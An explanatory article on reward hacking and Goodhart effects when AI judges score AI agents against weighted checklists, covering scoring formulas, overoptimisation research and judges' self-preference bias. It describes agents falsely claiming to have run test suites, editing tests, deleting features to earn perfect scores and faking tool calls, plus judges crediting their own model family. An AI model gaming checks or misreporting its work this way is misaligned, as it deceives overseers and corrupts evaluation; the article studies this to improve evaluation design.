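# Goodhart effects when an AI judge grades an AI agent's work, and what checklist design can do about them

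## How an AI judge grades an agent with a checklist

An AI judge, also called a grader, a verifier or an LLM-as-a-judge, is a language model that grades the work of an AI system. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the practice broadly, as the use of language models to evaluate objects, actions or decisions against predefined rules, criteria or preferences. Developers adopted AI judges because of the limits of older methods. Human experts can weigh a whole answer in its context, but they are slow, costly and not always consistent. Automatic metrics that count the words a text shares with a reference text are cheap and repeatable, but they miss most of what makes an answer good. An AI judge can assess free-form work in large quantities, though this does not establish that its verdicts are reliable.

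AI judges increasingly grade the work of agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over several steps, often with tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. An agent acts, receives a result and acts again until it stops. The run record, which most papers call a trajectory or transcript, is the full log of the agent's stated reasoning, its actions and their results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this log from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment the agent worked in. A flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

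### The judge's evidence

A judge usually has only the material its operator provides. In the simplest setup, this is the user's request and the agent's final reply. Grading only the result is called outcome grading. If the operator adds the record of the run, the judge can also do process grading, which assesses the steps the agent took.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured how much the extra material helps the judge. The test used a simulated customer-support desk whose written procedure requires an eligibility check before any refund. The software allows a refund without the check, and if the amount is right, the customer receives the same reply either way. Mohammadi planted single faults in correct runs, so that the right label for each of the 400 runs was known, and had one 14-billion-parameter model judge them under different conditions. When the judge saw only the request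 and the reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in each of the four types that left the reply unchanged. It flagged the fault-free originals of those runs just as often, because its input was identical, so it had not detected any of the faults. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

Some of that improvement came from the instruction. When the judge could see every step but was asked only about the reply, the gap between its flag rates on faulty runs and on their clean originals fell from 100 percentage points to 69. The faults were planted in runs from one simulated desk, and the mix of mistakes an agent makes on its own will be different.

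An agent can also follow a better process than another and still get a worse result. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) asked research agents for the total points scored by drivers over 28 in a particular Formula 1 race. A judge then answered twelve yes-or-no questions about each run record, such as whether the agent looked up the race results and whether it used a code interpreter for the sum. An agent built on GPT-4.1 found the right answer but scored 84 out of 100 for process, because it added the numbers without the tool. One built on GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 for process and got the answer wrong. A third, on o3-mini, scored 25, failed the task and only pretended to run the code interpreter. This is one of twenty tasks in the study, so it doesn't show how common such differences are. It does show why the judge needs the whole record, since the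 final answer alone doesn't reveal that a tool call never took place.

Practitioners disagree on how much weight to give an agent's process. Gritta and colleagues want process grading in any critical application, since an agent can reach a correct answer by a shortcut that will fail elsewhere. Anthropic says it is often better to grade what the agent produced, and warns against checking for an exact sequence of tool calls because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. But Gritta and colleagues also want questions that allow for different routes, and Anthropic also recommends grading a coding agent's record once tests cover the main result. *AgentLens* (2026), a review method for coding agents, scores both, with the end result graded separately from compliance with instructions, pitfalls along the way and the handling of tools.

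A run record is limited evidence because it contains only what the agent did. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) contrasts judges that use only the material they are given with judges that are themselves agents and use tools to gather missing evidence. An agent judge could run the tests itself instead of relying on the record.

### The form of the verdict

The oldest form of grading is a holistic score, a single number for the whole piece of work, often from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two pieces of work and picks the better one. Gu and colleagues report that AI judges agree with people more closely on these comparisons than on absolute scores. But a comparison only ranks the candidates against each other, so the judge picks a winner even when both runs are bad. With either method, the judge can also be given a reference answer to compare against, which *The Hitchhiker's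 Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends for factual tasks where the judge's own knowledge may fail.

A checklist, which most papers call a rubric, breaks the assessment into criteria. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and each usually has a weight. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give interpretability as one main advantage, because anyone can see which criterion lowered the score. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, experts wrote criteria with nonzero whole-number weights from −10 to 10. A negative weight marks something a good answer should not contain, such as a discussion of an irrelevant section of the tax code. Each criterion had to test one thing and include all the information needed to judge it.

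Checklists for agents are much the same. *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, has between 3 and 13 criteria per task. Its judge grades each criterion separately, with the agent's complete action history and every screenshot. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) applies 28 yes-or-no items to agents working in a command-line terminal. The items cover habits such as diagnosis, test quality and honest reporting. The judge marks an item true only if it finds specific evidence in the run record, and otherwise leaves it false.

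There is some evidence that written criteria help. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave judges of various sizes pairs of medical answers, one approved by practitioners and one that the researchers had deliberately altered. With a checklist, judges of every size more often scored the approved answer higher, and the smallest judges improved most. The judges used the checklist as guidance for a single rating from 1 to 10, and they graded single answers. The result therefore supports writing the criteria down, but it is weaker evidence for adding up separate verdicts on an agent's long run.

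### From verdicts to a score

To turn the verdicts into one number, a common method adds the weights of the positive criteria that the work met to the weights of the negative criteria that it avoided, and divides by the sum of all the weights, ignoring minus signs. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

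where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. The result lies between 0 and 1.

A coding agent asked to fix a bug might be graded on five criteria. It should reproduce the failure before changing anything, so that a later success is evidence that the fix worked (weight 2). It should fix the cause of the bug (3), then run the project's full automatic test suite (2) and say what it left untested (1). The fifth criterion has a negative weight (−2) and applies if the agent edited a test to make it pass. Suppose the agent reproduced the failure, fixed the cause and edited no tests, but then ran only one test, claimed in its closing message to have run the full suite, and didn't say what it left untested.

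| Criterion | Weight | Did it happen? | Points from a correct judge | Points from a judge that accepts the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the failure first | 2 | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Changed the code at the cause | 3 | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Ran the full test suite afterwards | 2 | No | 0 | 2 |
| Said what was left untested | 1 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Edited a test to make it pass | −2 | No | 2 | 2 |
| Score | | | 7/10 = 0.7 | 9/10 = 0.9 |

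Oddly, an agent that does nothing scores 0.2 under this formula, because it has edited no test. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes another common version, which subtracts the penalties incurred, divides by the positive weights only and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Under that version the idle agent gets 0, and the agent in the example gets 5/8, or about 0.63. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, count avoided pitfalls as credit, as in the first formula, and point out that very different sets of verdicts can add up to the same total. An agent that never found the cause of the bug but satisfied the other four criteria would also score 0.7, though few engineers would call the two runs equally good. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes the same problem with its own formula, in which meeting easy criteria can make up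 for missing a critical one.

### Three uses of the score

Benchmarks use the score to compare systems on a fixed set of tasks. MyPCBench reports the average weighted score and a stricter figure, the share of tasks on which the agent met every criterion. The bug-fixing agent fails the stricter standard under either judge because it never said what it left untested. A benchmark score does not change the agent directly, but developers who use it to choose between versions of the agent select for whatever raises the score.

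In reinforcement learning, the judge's score becomes the reward. The model being trained, called the policy, makes several attempts at the same task, and the judge scores each one. For an agent, each attempt is a whole run. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and those like the low-scoring ones less likely. Gunjal and colleagues drew 16 answers to each question from a 7-billion-parameter model, had GPT-4o-mini score them, updated the model and repeated the cycle over sets of about 20,000 questions. Many set-ups also penalise the policy for drifting too far from its starting point, as Shan and Shao describe. The score is the only information the policy receives about what good work is, so training reinforces anything that raises the score, whether or not the checklist's writer intended it.

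An agent can also use a judge to revise its own work before handing it over. In the system described in Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, a developer supplies a checklist, the agent produces a draft, and a grader reports which criteria passed and which failed. The agent then revises, by default for up to three rounds. In one of Anthropic's examples, the grader catches a citation to a press release where the task required a company's official annual report, and the agent finds the right document. The grader runs in a separate context window, without the agent's earlier text. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* says this is meant to keep the agent's reasoning from influencing the verdict. Unlike a benchmark, this setup tells the agent exactly where it lost credit, and the agent can respond either by doing the missing work or by describing its work differently.

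### How the score can mislead

In all of these uses, the score stands in for the quality of the work. Goodhart's law is usually paraphrased as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target", though researchers distinguish several variants. In AI training, the corresponding term is reward hacking, which means that a system raises its score in ways that do not improve the work or that harm it, whether or not it intends to deceive.

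The bug-fixing example shows how this can start. A second agent might do exactly the same work but report honestly that it ran one test and left the rest untested. A correct judge gives this agent 0.8 and the agent that made the false claim 0.7. A judge that believes the false claim still gives the honest agent 0.8 but gives the other agent 0.9. Anyone who then picks the higher-scoring run, or trains a model on these scores, favours the false report.

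A judge gives false credit when it marks an unmet criterion as met. Mahmoud and colleagues call this verifier failure, and they look for it by comparing the proxy score, given by the judge used in training, with a reference score from three strong models by different developers. They treat the reference score as more reliable, but not as the truth. Even on answers from a model that had not yet trained against any of these judges, GPT-4o-mini credited 10.3% of the criteria in medicine and 19.8% in science when most of the three reference models did not. For the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 4.8% and 5.5%. Giving the judge the whole run record does not remove the problem. In Mohammadi's experiment, the judge that checked every step caught every skipped eligibility check but flagged only 18% of the replies containing an invented promise to the customer.

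A score can also mislead when every verdict is correct. Suppose the agent satisfies all five criteria with a fix that also writes users' passwords to a log file. The fix scores 1.0 because no criterion mentions passwords. This is an omission, an important quality that the checklist does not cover. A more accurate judge would give the same score. A reference score based on the same checklist would have the same gap, so Mahmoud and colleagues look for omissions separately, using judges who rate the work without the checklist.

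False credit may be more likely when the judge and agent belong to the same model family, meaning models from one developer that share architecture, training data or training methods. A model that treats one passing test as proof of a fix when it is the agent may accept the same test as proof when it is the judge. There is also evidence that judges show self-preference, grading their own output, or their family's, more generously than it deserves. A separate context window keeps the agent's reasoning from the judge but does not remove any habits they share. Omissions from the checklist do not depend on which model is the judge, but they may depend on who wrote the checklist. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write theirs, and a model that overlooks some quality in its own work may well leave it off the list.

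## Why a score can rise while the work gets worse

False credit for a claimed test run is only one way that selecting for a score can make it a worse measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four. In the paper, a metric stands in for a goal that nobody can observe directly, and a Goodhart effect occurs when optimising the metric breaks down the statistical relationship between the two. Here the goal is good work by the agent, and the metric is the agent's checklist score.

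### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a developer runs the bug-fixing agent a hundred times and keeps the run with the highest score. The winner probably did good work, but it probably also had some luck, for instance because the judge misread a long log in its favour. In the simplest model, the score $S$ is the true quality $Q$ plus an independent random error $E$ that averages zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that if quality and error both follow a normal distribution, the expected quality of a run with score $s$ is

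$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S=s] = \bar{Q} + (s-\bar{Q})\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

where $\bar{Q}$ is the average quality. If the average run scores 0.5, the winner scores 0.9 and the error varies as much as quality does, the winner's expected quality is 0.7. It is worse than it looks but still better than average, and under these assumptions a higher score always means better expected work.

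Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, treats it as the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule can correct for it. The two positions are compatible. The developer can use Bayes' rule to discount the winning score, but if every run's score is equally noisy, discounting doesn't change their order, and the developer keeps the same run.

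How much harm comes from optimizing a metric depends on how its error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the metric as the sum of the goal and an error. If the error is normally distributed, there is very little harm. But if it follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, huge errors are more common than huge differences in quality, and the correlation between metric and goal turns negative among the top scores.

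In extremal Goodhart, selecting for high scores turns up cases unlike those used to check the metric. Imagine that engineers review some ordinary runs and find that the ones meeting all five criteria nearly always leave the program working. The developer then generates thousands more runs, and in one of them the agent deletes the whole untested feature that contained the bug. This removes the cause of the bug, and the agent also meets the other four criteria, so it earns a perfect score. The engineers' finding was correct only for the kind of runs they had reviewed. *Embedded Agency* compares the problem to extrapolation and describes it as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

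Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on the metric, or on something connected with it, in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's plainest example is a teacher who changes the students' grades. Careful agents tend to reproduce a failure before fixing it, and they also write better fixes, so a criterion that gives two points for reproducing the failure predicts quality among agents that weren't trained on it. Once training rewards the step, an agent can learn to run the failing case and ignore the output. It gets the two points, but its fix is no better because the training didn't make it more careful.

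Adversarial Goodhart requires another party that responds to the metric for its own reasons. An agent that claims to have run the full test suite because judges reward such claims would be an example. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases where the person in charge creates that party's motive by offering an incentive. They call these cobra effects, after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed the snakes. Training on a judge's score fits this description well, because the reward shapes what the agent does.

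The categories overlap. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the ordinary cobra effect as a form of causal Goodhart, while Gao and colleagues reserve "adversarial" for a policy that actively manipulates the proxy. A false test report that a policy learned by trial and error could fit either category. The distinctions are more useful for choosing a remedy. Averaging several verdicts from the judge reduces random noise, but it would not help with the deleted feature or the empty reproduction step, and it helps with the false report only if the judge sometimes detects it.

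### Qualities that the checklist omits

The deleted feature got through because the checklist had no criterion requiring the program to still do everything it did before. A simple example shows how such an omission can make the work worse when effort is limited. Suppose an agent has ten units of effort to divide among five qualities, and the value of its work is the sum of the square roots of the effort put into each, so every quality has diminishing returns. The value is highest when the agent puts two units into each quality, which gives $5\sqrt{2} \approx 7.07$. If a checklist covers only four of the qualities and counts them in the same way, an agent that optimises the checklist moves the last two units to those four, and the value of its work falls to $4\sqrt{2.5} \approx 6.32$.

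| How the agent spends its effort | Checklist score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units evenly over all five qualities | 5.66 | 7.07 |
| 10 units evenly over the four covered qualities | 6.32 | 6.32 |
| The same, if the fifth quality is indispensable | 6.32 | 0 |
| 10 units evenly over only two covered qualities | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| 20 units evenly over the four covered qualities | 8.94 | 8.94 |

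The score rises by 12% and the value falls by 11%, although the judge has made no mistake. If work without the fifth quality is worthless, the value falls to zero and the score still rises by 12%. The last two rows show why a developer might not notice the loss. If an agent starts out neglecting three of the qualities, training on the incomplete checklist raises the value of its work from 4.47 to 6.32. If the agent also becomes capable enough to put in twice the effort, its work is better than the original optimum even though it ignores the fifth quality.

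Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied such omissions in general in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and an AI system has a fixed objective that covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so the system can't raise every attribute indefinitely. It raises its objective to the maximum, or without limit if there is no maximum. Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every uncovered attribute ends at its minimum. They note that this need not be a loss, since the minimum may be tolerable.

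Their second theorem gives two conditions under which completely optimising an objective that leaves out some attributes pushes utility below any level one names. First, for any level of utility, the set of possible states of the world at least that good must be compact, which they explain loosely as meaning that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Second, an uncovered attribute must be able to fall far enough. The result holds for any choice of covered attributes and any optimisation algorithm. In their example, a recommendation system has four goals, but its objective contains only two of them, advertising revenue and the quality of engagement. Overall utility rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. The other pairs of goals also end in a loss.

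Whether an omission is harmless or dangerous depends on how far the omitted quality can fall. In the square-root example, the worst an agent can do on the fifth quality is ignore it, so the loss stops at 0.75. Similarly, an agent that ignores code comments does limited harm. But one that writes users' passwords to a log file can do more harm than its bug fix does good.

Economists had described the same tension in employment thirty years earlier. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) considered workers who divide their attention among tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Their leading example was the proposal to pay teachers by their students' test results, which critics feared would make teachers drill the basic skills in the tests and give up on curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right.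 In one version of their model, a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, without which the job has no value. The best contract that ties pay linearly to the measurement then has no bonus, because any bonus would draw all the contractor's effort to finishing on time. This result assumes that contractors will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed wage and divide their effort as the homeowner prefers.

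It also assumes that the two tasks compete. For a case with one measured and one unmeasured task, where the worker does some of both and the measurement is exact, their formula for the best bonus reduces to

$$a = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $B_1$ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, and $B_2$ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. The fraction comes from the worker's costs and is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. If the two kinds of work compete, the bonus should be smaller than $B_1$, and it can even be negative. If doing one makes the other easier, the fraction is negative and the bonus should be larger than $B_1$. For example, reproducing a failure often helps to find its cause, so rewarding reproduction may improve diagnosis even when the judge can't tell whether the agent found the real cause.

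*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI systems. It assumes that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the evaluation and partly on what its developer actually wants. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 measures the influence of the evaluation, so each uncovered quality keeps only $1-\lambda$ of its proper weight. The paper proves that the agent then puts less effort into uncovered qualities than the developer would like, however it was trained. The size of the loss depends heavily on $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and equal weights, the agent in the square-root example still spends about 0.6 units on the fifth quality, and the value of its work is 6.90, compared with 6.32 when $\lambda = 1$.

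Wang and Huang call the distortion inevitable, but that conclusion depends heavily on their assumptions. They assume that the evaluation influences the agent's behavior to some degree, and that each quality depends only on the effort spent on it, which excludes cases where work on one quality improves another. They also argue that the problem grows with the number of tools an agent has. Each tool brings at least one quality to check, and each pair of tools that interact adds at least one more. If all pairs interact, ten tools give at least 55 qualities and twenty give at least 210. If the checklist grows from 10 to 20 criteria, its coverage then falls from about 18% to under 10%. This is a good reason to expect gaps in checklists for agents, but it is weaker evidence of growing harm, because many of the missing qualities may hardly matter, and one criterion about the final result can catch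 mistakes in several interactions.

### How far optimisation can go before quality falls

Gao and colleagues measured this process from start to finish in 2022, using learned reward models. A reward model learns from many comparisons between pairs of answers, then gives each new answer a single score. It has the same role in training as a checklist judge, but without a checklist. Collecting enough human comparisons was too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models learned to imitate it from those labels. The researchers then optimised a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

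They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the highest-scoring one. The other method was reinforcement learning. In both, the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on climbing. The researchers plotted it against $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from its starting point. The curves that fitted were

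$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha' - \beta' \log d)$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold score and the coefficients depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the peak comes at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000 and then confirmed it with $n$ up to 60,000, which makes it a real prediction. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A penalty for moving away from the starting model worked much like stopping early, though the researchers warned that this finding could depend on the training settings.

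Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. If longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, a proxy may learn to reward length and keep rewarding it beyond the point where it helps. Simple random noise can't explain the fall, because with such noise a higher proxy score always means better expected quality. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects, because their GPT-3 models were too weak to manipulate the proxy, and they cautioned that more capable models might break the pattern. The experiment also could not detect any difference between the gold model's preferences and what people want.

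Later work supports the shape of the curve more than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the reference and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn directly from comparisons without a separate reward model. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n curve, fit with similar error.

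Where the peak lies should depend on how much the proxy knows. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the true gain in a simple model where the qualities of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution:

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, $K$ is the KL divergence that training allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy, and $p$ is the chance that a possible answer is relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit, and more data raises it only slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase the gain by about 40%.

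In experiments over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. Plain $\log M$ explained nearly as much, and slightly more for the smallest proxy when the comparisons were noisy. A checklist judge doesn't learn its criteria from a set of comparisons, so the formula doesn't apply directly. The underlying idea probably still applies, because optimisation can't extract more knowledge about good work than the checklist and judge contain.

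In their proof, Aouad and colleagues construct a proxy that estimates true quality as well as the available comparisons allow. With such a proxy, the expected true score equals the expected proxy score, so optimising harder brings smaller gains but never an expected loss. If the proxy merely lacked information, quality would therefore level off. For quality to fall, the proxy has to make errors that the policy can learn to exploit.

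### Bias that the policy can increase

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise for checklist judges. They write the judge's score for a response $y$ as

$$J(y) = Q(y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

where $Q$ is true quality, $B$ is the judge's bias and $\varepsilon$ is noise. They define reward hacking as a period of training in which the average bias rises while the average quality stays level or falls.

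A judge can be badly biased without causing any hacking. Many training algorithms, including the one that Wang and colleagues used, compare the score of each attempt with the average for all attempts at the same task. For attempt $i$, the difference is

$$J_i - \bar{J} = (Q_i - \bar{Q}) + (B_i - \bar{B}) + (\varepsilon_i - \bar{\varepsilon})$$

If the judge overscores every attempt by the same amount, $B_i$ equals $\bar{B}$ and the bias cancels. In the earlier example of two bug-fixing agents, the honest run deserves 0.8 and the one with the false test report deserves 0.7. Their average is 0.75, so the honest run is 0.05 above it. A judge that adds 0.1 to everything gives 0.9 and 0.8, and the honest run is still 0.05 above the average. A judge that accepts the false claim gives the honest run 0.8 and the other 0.9. The honest run is then 0.05 below the average, and training makes false claims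 more likely. As false claims become more common, the average bias rises even though the judge hasn't changed.

The bias also cancels out when a judge is lenient on some tasks and strict on others, as long as it treats all attempts at the same task alike. But a constant bonus can still lift poor work over a fixed pass mark, and if scores can't exceed 1, it can give good and excellent runs the same score. Over many training attempts, random errors unrelated to the response tend to average out, but a developer who picks the single highest-scoring run is more likely to pick one whose score was raised by error.

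A policy does not always learn to exploit a bias in its judge, even when it could. Wang and colleagues added a bonus of 0.5 to a judge's score for responses with a chosen feature, such as praise for their own quality. They tried four features on each of two datasets. In six of the eight settings, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the proxy score, which included the bonus, rose while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell. The policy did not learn to do this in the other two settings, and the researchers suspect that the rewarded behaviour was so rare there that the policy would have needed much longer to discover it.

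Their measure of quality was the score from a judge using the same checklist without the bonus, so it could not detect problems the checklist left out. If $Q$ is the true value of the work, anything the checklist leaves out belongs in the bias term, $B$. For example, the fix that logs passwords has a large $B$.

### Why the theory can't predict the damage

Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, apart from trivial cases, a proxy is completely safe from hacking only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true objective (as summarised by Aouad and colleagues). No practical checklist will meet that standard. But the proof shows only that a harmful policy exists, and training may never find it, as in the two settings where Wang and colleagues saw no hacking.

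The predictions of disaster need much stronger assumptions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes that the system fully optimises an objective that never changes, whereas real training runs stop and developers revise their checklists. They also prove that the loss disappears if the system can't affect the uncovered attributes. Regularly updating the objective can also guarantee improvement, under three conditions. Each version must cover the attributes that matter most at that moment, the system must change the world slowly compared with the updates, and it must sacrifice uncovered attributes only where that serves the covered ones. Without the third condition, the safest course in the worst case is to switch the system off immediately.

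Even where a theorem applies, the size of the loss depends on quantities the theorem takes as given, such as the thickness of the error's tail or how far an uncovered quality can fall. Gao and colleagues fitted the coefficients in their curves to completed experiments, and another judge or task would have its own coefficients. Wang and Huang propose an index that developers could calculate before release to see which qualities an agent will neglect. It compares the weight each quality has in the agent's behaviour with the weight it ought to have. The index equals $1-\lambda$ for every uncovered quality, so it can't distinguish a missing code comment from a leaked password. To use it, a developer would first have to list the qualities the checklist leaves out.

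## Do judges favour their own model family?

A constant bonus for a judge's own model family would mostly cancel out in training, but it would still distort a benchmark, since models from other families don't get it. If the judge grades particular mistakes leniently or rewards a particular way of writing, the favouritism can affect training too.

Both are hard to measure, because a judge that scores its own answers highest may simply have written the best ones. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B judged each other's answers alongside their own. Qwen preferred its own answers in 52.3% of comparisons, while Llama preferred Qwen's in 50%. The combined verdict of three other strong models favoured Qwen's answers in 54.5%, so Qwen, if anything, slightly underrated its own answers, even though it preferred them more often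 than Llama did.

The safest way to separate favouritism from deserved praise is to use tasks where a program can check each verdict. Without such a check, researchers can compare the judge's scores with human scores, or have different judges score the same answer.

### Criteria that code can check

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models complete the same tasks and then grade all the answers, including their own, against checklists. The models came from five families: Gemma 3, Llama 4, Qwen 3, Claude 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT (GPT-5 and the open-weight GPT-oss-120B).

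Two of the benchmarks have criteria that code can check. IFEval consists of 541 prompts with instructions such as avoiding commas. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems with hidden tests, and the researchers turned each test into a criterion, which gave them 5,685 criteria for 177 problems. They could therefore count false credit exactly. If $F(J,G)$ is the share of model $G$'s failed criteria that judge $J$ marks as met, the self-preference ratio is

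$$\frac{F(J,J)}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{G\in S}F(J,G)}$$

where $S$ is the set of models outside the judge's family. A ratio of 1 means that the judge gives its own failures false credit as often as it does those of unrelated models, and a ratio of 1.5 means 50% more often. General leniency doesn't count as bias, because it raises both halves of the fraction.

The table gives the ratios, with the underlying rates for LiveCodeBench. It also includes HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose criteria code cannot check.

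| Judge | IFEval ratio | HealthBench ratio | LiveCodeBench ratio | False credit for own failures (LiveCodeBench) | False credit for unrelated models' failures (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 13.9% | 9.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 59.7% | 61.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.03 | 52.3% | 50.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.17 | 79.2% | 67.8% |
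| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 0.71 | 1.34 | 77.8% | 57.9% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.06 | 0.96 | 2.21 | 28.8% | 13.0% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 30.4% | 28.1% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 1.12 | 0.83 | 6.3% | 7.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 1.00 | 5.97 | 19.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 1.54 | 20.15 | 38.0% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 0.90 | 1.71 | 38.0% | 22.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.78 | 29.7% | 16.6% |

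On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios are above 1, but only those of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 235B are clearly beyond chance. The counts are small because the models failed few of these instructions. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47, for example, is based on 32 failures of its own, 7 of which it wrongly marked as passes. On LiveCodeBench, eight judges have ratios clearly above 1. Qwen 3 235B shows no self-preference there, but only 65% of its verdicts were right, so a low ratio doesn't mean a judge is accurate.

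Judges also gave false credit to other models in their own family. GPT-5 gave false credit for failures in GPT-oss-120B's programs about 12 times as often as for failures in unrelated models' programs. GPT-oss-120B favoured GPT-5 by a factor of about 9, more than it favoured itself. For the two Claude judges, the family ratios were 1.7 and 1.6.

### GPT-5's ratio of 20

On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's verdicts were right 97% of the time, but it gave false credit on 128 of the 337 tests that its own programs failed (38%). For unrelated models' programs, it gave false credit on 252 of 17,722 failed tests, an average of 1.9% per model. The rate for its own programs is 20 times as high, mainly because GPT-5 rarely makes this mistake with other models' work. Claude Haiku 4.5 also missed 38% of its own failures, but its ratio is only 1.7 because it missed 22% of other models' failures too. GPT-5 still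 has the widest gap of the twelve judges in percentage points, at 36 points, followed by Llama 4 Maverick at 20 points.

The 337 failures are also not independent, because each problem has 32 tests on average and one misunderstanding can make a program fail many of them. Pombal and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 16.6 to 24.6, but they calculated it by resampling individual tests rather than problems, so it is probably too narrow.

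A judge could also produce such a ratio without favouring itself. Suppose a problem asks for the number of different routes through a grid, and GPT-5 misreads it as allowing routes that cross themselves. Its program is correct under that misreading. When GPT-5 later grades the program, it may misread the problem the same way, and it will then pass the program unless something in the test exposes the mistake. If another model's program contains a different mistake, that program conflicts with GPT-5's reading of the problem, so GPT-5 detects the fault.

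Pombal and colleagues tested a related explanation, that strong models make subtle mistakes that any judge would struggle to spot. They grouped the programs by how accurately all twelve judges had graded them. If difficulty explained everything, GPT-5's ratio would fall to 1 within each group. It was 13.7 where the judges were right 50–60% of the time, 14.7 at 60–70% and 7.4 at 70–80%. In the 80–90% group, GPT-5 gave its own failures no false credit. They also calculated the ratio using only tests that GPT-5 and one other model had both failed. It was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B.

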